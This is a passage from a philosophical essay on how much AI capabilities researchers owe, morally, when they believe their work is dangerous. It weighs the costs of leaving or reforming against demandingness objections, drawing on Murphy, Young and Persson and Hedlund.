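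Some researchers would lose little by leaving and still find it almost unbearable. One of Barry's critics, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, proposes limiting duties to help by how psychologically difficult they are. Barry replies that Scrooge, who finds it agonising to get his trousers muddy to save a child, would then have to do almost nothing, while a generous person would have to give nearly everything. A researcher who can't bear to miss the next breakthrough deserves some sympathy, but his feelings don't reduce what he owes other people.

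### Paying for what others fail to do

Leaving is a bigger sacrifice for Ruth and Mateo because most of their colleagues stay. If the whole industry slowed, they could keep their jobs, and no rival would take advantage. They might appeal to Liam Murphy's principle, mentioned earlier, that nobody has to do more than they would if everyone did their part. Murphy calls this the "compliance condition", according to *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory [Book Review]*.

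Murphy doesn't think a duty is mistaken just because it asks a great deal. He says that objecting to a duty on that ground amounts to little more than approving of the way things are. He objects instead to making people who do their part also do the part of those who don't. So his principle doesn't excuse a researcher whose only complaint is that leaving would require a large sacrifice.

*fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), a blog post, replies that people in desperate need shouldn't have to suffer for others' failings either, and that their suffering is much worse than the extra burden of helping them. If Ruth leaves the capabilities researchers' joint work half done because the others won't help, the garment worker in the Philippines, who has failed nobody, bears the consequences.

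The compliance condition is also hard to apply to duties not to harm. Murphy defends it for duties to benefit people, where we can think of ourselves as sharing a task and ask how much each of us must do. But each person has the whole duty not to poison their neighbours, rather than a share of it, and that duty doesn't grow when other people poison theirs.

Other people can, however, make the duty harder to obey. Imagine five farms whose pesticide gets into a village's wells. If all five stop using it, each loses $10,000 a year, but a farm that stops alone loses $60,000 because the others can undercut its prices. If the compliance condition covered harm, a farmer would be allowed to keep poisoning the village to avoid losing the extra $50,000, which can't be right. The unfairness to her comes from the other farmers, not the villagers, so the other farmers should make up her loss.

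Even if the condition did cover harm, it wouldn't help Ruth much. Suppose every frontier company slows down, nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut, and the companies' shares fall by half. Ruth's savings include $5 million in vested shares, while Mateo's are all in cash.

| | Ruth | Mateo |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on unvested shares | $3,000,000 | $150,000 |
| Loss on vested shares | $2,500,000 | None |
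| **Total if the whole industry slows** | **$5,500,000** | **$150,000** |
| **Total if the researcher leaves alone** | **$6,350,000** | **$520,000** |

Ruth would lose most of the money even if everyone behaved well, because other people's failure to act adds only about 15% to her loss. That failure more than triples Mateo's loss and also forces his family to move, so he has a real complaint about unfairness.

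A general slowdown would therefore be better for both of them. Lichtenberg makes a similar point about San Francisco's ban on plastic bags in supermarkets, which means shoppers don't each have to find out whether the bags do harm and break the habit alone. A legal limit on training would likewise mean that researchers don't have to judge the danger by themselves and give up a career over it. Those who find leaving too great a sacrifice have a particular reason to support such a limit.

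Ruth couldn't easily object to losing $5.5 million to such a limit. Barry thinks that how much a person ought to sacrifice is closely linked to how much others may make her sacrifice. If Ruth ought to give up more than $5.5 million voluntarily, a law that takes that amount doesn't wrong her.

### Being too busy, or thinking it is someone else's job

After Ruth stops contributing, she may still have the responsibility Young describes, which is to help change the industry. In *Responsibility for Justice*, Young discusses several ways people avoid this kind of responsibility, and two of them are especially tempting for AI researchers.

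One excuse is that the people close to us need all our time. Ruth has children to bring up, and perhaps a parent who is ill. Young takes this seriously, because such demands are real and never stop. But she thinks people have to live with the tension between near and distant obligations, and that the near ones don't cancel the others. If they did, almost everyone would be exempt. The excuse is also weaker with AI than with sweatshops, because an AI catastrophe would kill Ruth's children too. She might fairly miss a campaign meeting to look after a sick child, but having children wouldn't excuse her from doing anything for ten years.

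The other excuse is that the problem is somebody else's job. Ruth's company has a safety team, and governments have institutes that test AI models. Young replies that often nobody has the particular job of correcting a structural injustice. The state is the obvious candidate, but it usually needs pressure and support from its citizens to act. A safety team can't do the job alone either if it has no power to stop a training run. Ruth can sensibly leave the technical testing to people who are better at it and still tell legislators that the testers need more power.

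### A responsibility without an end

Ruth could answer that these replies leave her with a responsibility she can never finish.

But a duty can last for the rest of your life without demanding much. You never finish obeying the speed limit, and nobody thinks that is too demanding, while looking after a newborn can be exhausting even for a week. Whether a duty is too demanding depends on how much it takes from the rest of a person's life. Ruth's would be too demanding if she had to keep campaigning until the race stopped. If she only has to contribute a reasonable share for as long as the problem lasts, her duty is open-ended but not too demanding. Once she had done this year's share, she would have done enough for this year, even though she would have more to do next year.

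Some duties, such as the duty to help people in need, seem to bind us but let each of us choose when and how to act. The philosopher S. Andrew Schroeder suggests that these duties belong to groups rather than individuals. We can adapt this to AI by saying that present and former capabilities researchers, as a group, must do something about the danger they created. Ruth could take a year off to care for a parent without failing in any duty, provided others carried on. If they all took the year off, the group would fail in its duty.

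People could then fairly ask who had agreed to do what, so the group needs a way to divide the work. Ruth shouldn't assume that somebody else is covering for her.

Lichtenberg (2010), in *Oughts and Cans*, doubts that words like "duty" and "obligation" suit responsibilities as demanding as those of the rich towards the very poor. In her other article, she suggests that such language may not be the best way to get people to act, though she doesn't want them to think acting is optional. This seems right about how to talk to Mateo, but it is a less convincing reason to stop talking about duty to someone who has nine million dollars and is still doing capabilities work.

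### Who owes more

In *The future of AI in our hands*, Persson and Hedlund (2021) use five principles from debates about climate change to distribute responsibility for guiding AI.

*Effectiveness* gives most responsibility to those who can do most good with it, mainly big companies, influential international organisations and powerful governments. *Ability* gives more responsibility to people with knowledge, money or influence. *Desert* normally concerns what someone has already done, but Persson and Hedlund extend it to people who are now creating risks or possible benefits, a group that includes nearly everyone who works with AI.

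*Equality* and *need* partly support the opposite conclusion. The benefits and risks of AI will probably be shared more equally if more kinds of people help decide about it, and those most vulnerable to its effects have a special claim to a say. Persson and Hedlund think responsibility has to come with influence, since it makes little sense to tell people that something is their responsibility and then ignore them.

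On these principles, the head of Ruth's company owes more than Ruth, because he creates more of the risk and can do more about it. Ruth owes more than Mateo for the same reasons. An outside security expert who has never worked on capabilities can do a lot about the risk, but deserves less of the burden. The garment worker has a claim to be heard, but she owes hardly anything because she has contributed almost nothing to the risk and can't do much about it.

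Persson and Hedlund also ask whether being able to help with something so important is enough to make a person responsible for it. They think it is, up to a point, but warn against placing an unreasonable share of the burden on the most able people. The security expert can appeal to this warning to limit her obligations. It helps Ruth less, because she is both able to help and partly responsible for the danger.

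They have since argued separately that AI experts, as a profession, are partly responsible for harmful effects they could foresee, even when the technology works exactly as intended. For example, a search engine that learns a user's habits may show someone who distrusts vaccines more reasons to distrust them. The experts understand such effects better than anyone else and are well placed to prevent them. If this is right, Ruth can't say that her responsibility ends when the training data is clean.

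Persson and Hedlund worry, though, that giving experts more responsibility will also give them more power at other people's expense. So Ruth should help the public and its representatives decide how much risk to accept, rather than try to settle it with a few colleagues.

The table below applies all this to the four responses, assuming that Ruth and Mateo are right about the danger.

| Response | Main cost | Duty it can meet | Strength of the demandingness objection |
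|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a task | A lost promotion, or dismissal | Not to contribute to that project | Weak for Ruth. Serious for Mateo if dismissal would cost him his visa |
| Leaving | Unvested shares, income, friendships and perhaps a visa | Not to contribute at all, and to warn if the researcher gives reasons | Weak for Ruth. Strong against making Mateo leave at once, but weak once he has another sponsor |
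| Changing one's work | Some pay or status, and a chosen specialism | Not to contribute, if the new work is really separate, and part of the duty to prevent harm | Weak for both if a suitable job is available |
| Reform from within | Time, and the goodwill of managers | Part of the responsibility to change the industry, but not the duty to stop contributing | Weak against a fair share of effort, strong against an unlimited amount. It doesn't excuse continuing the dangerous work |
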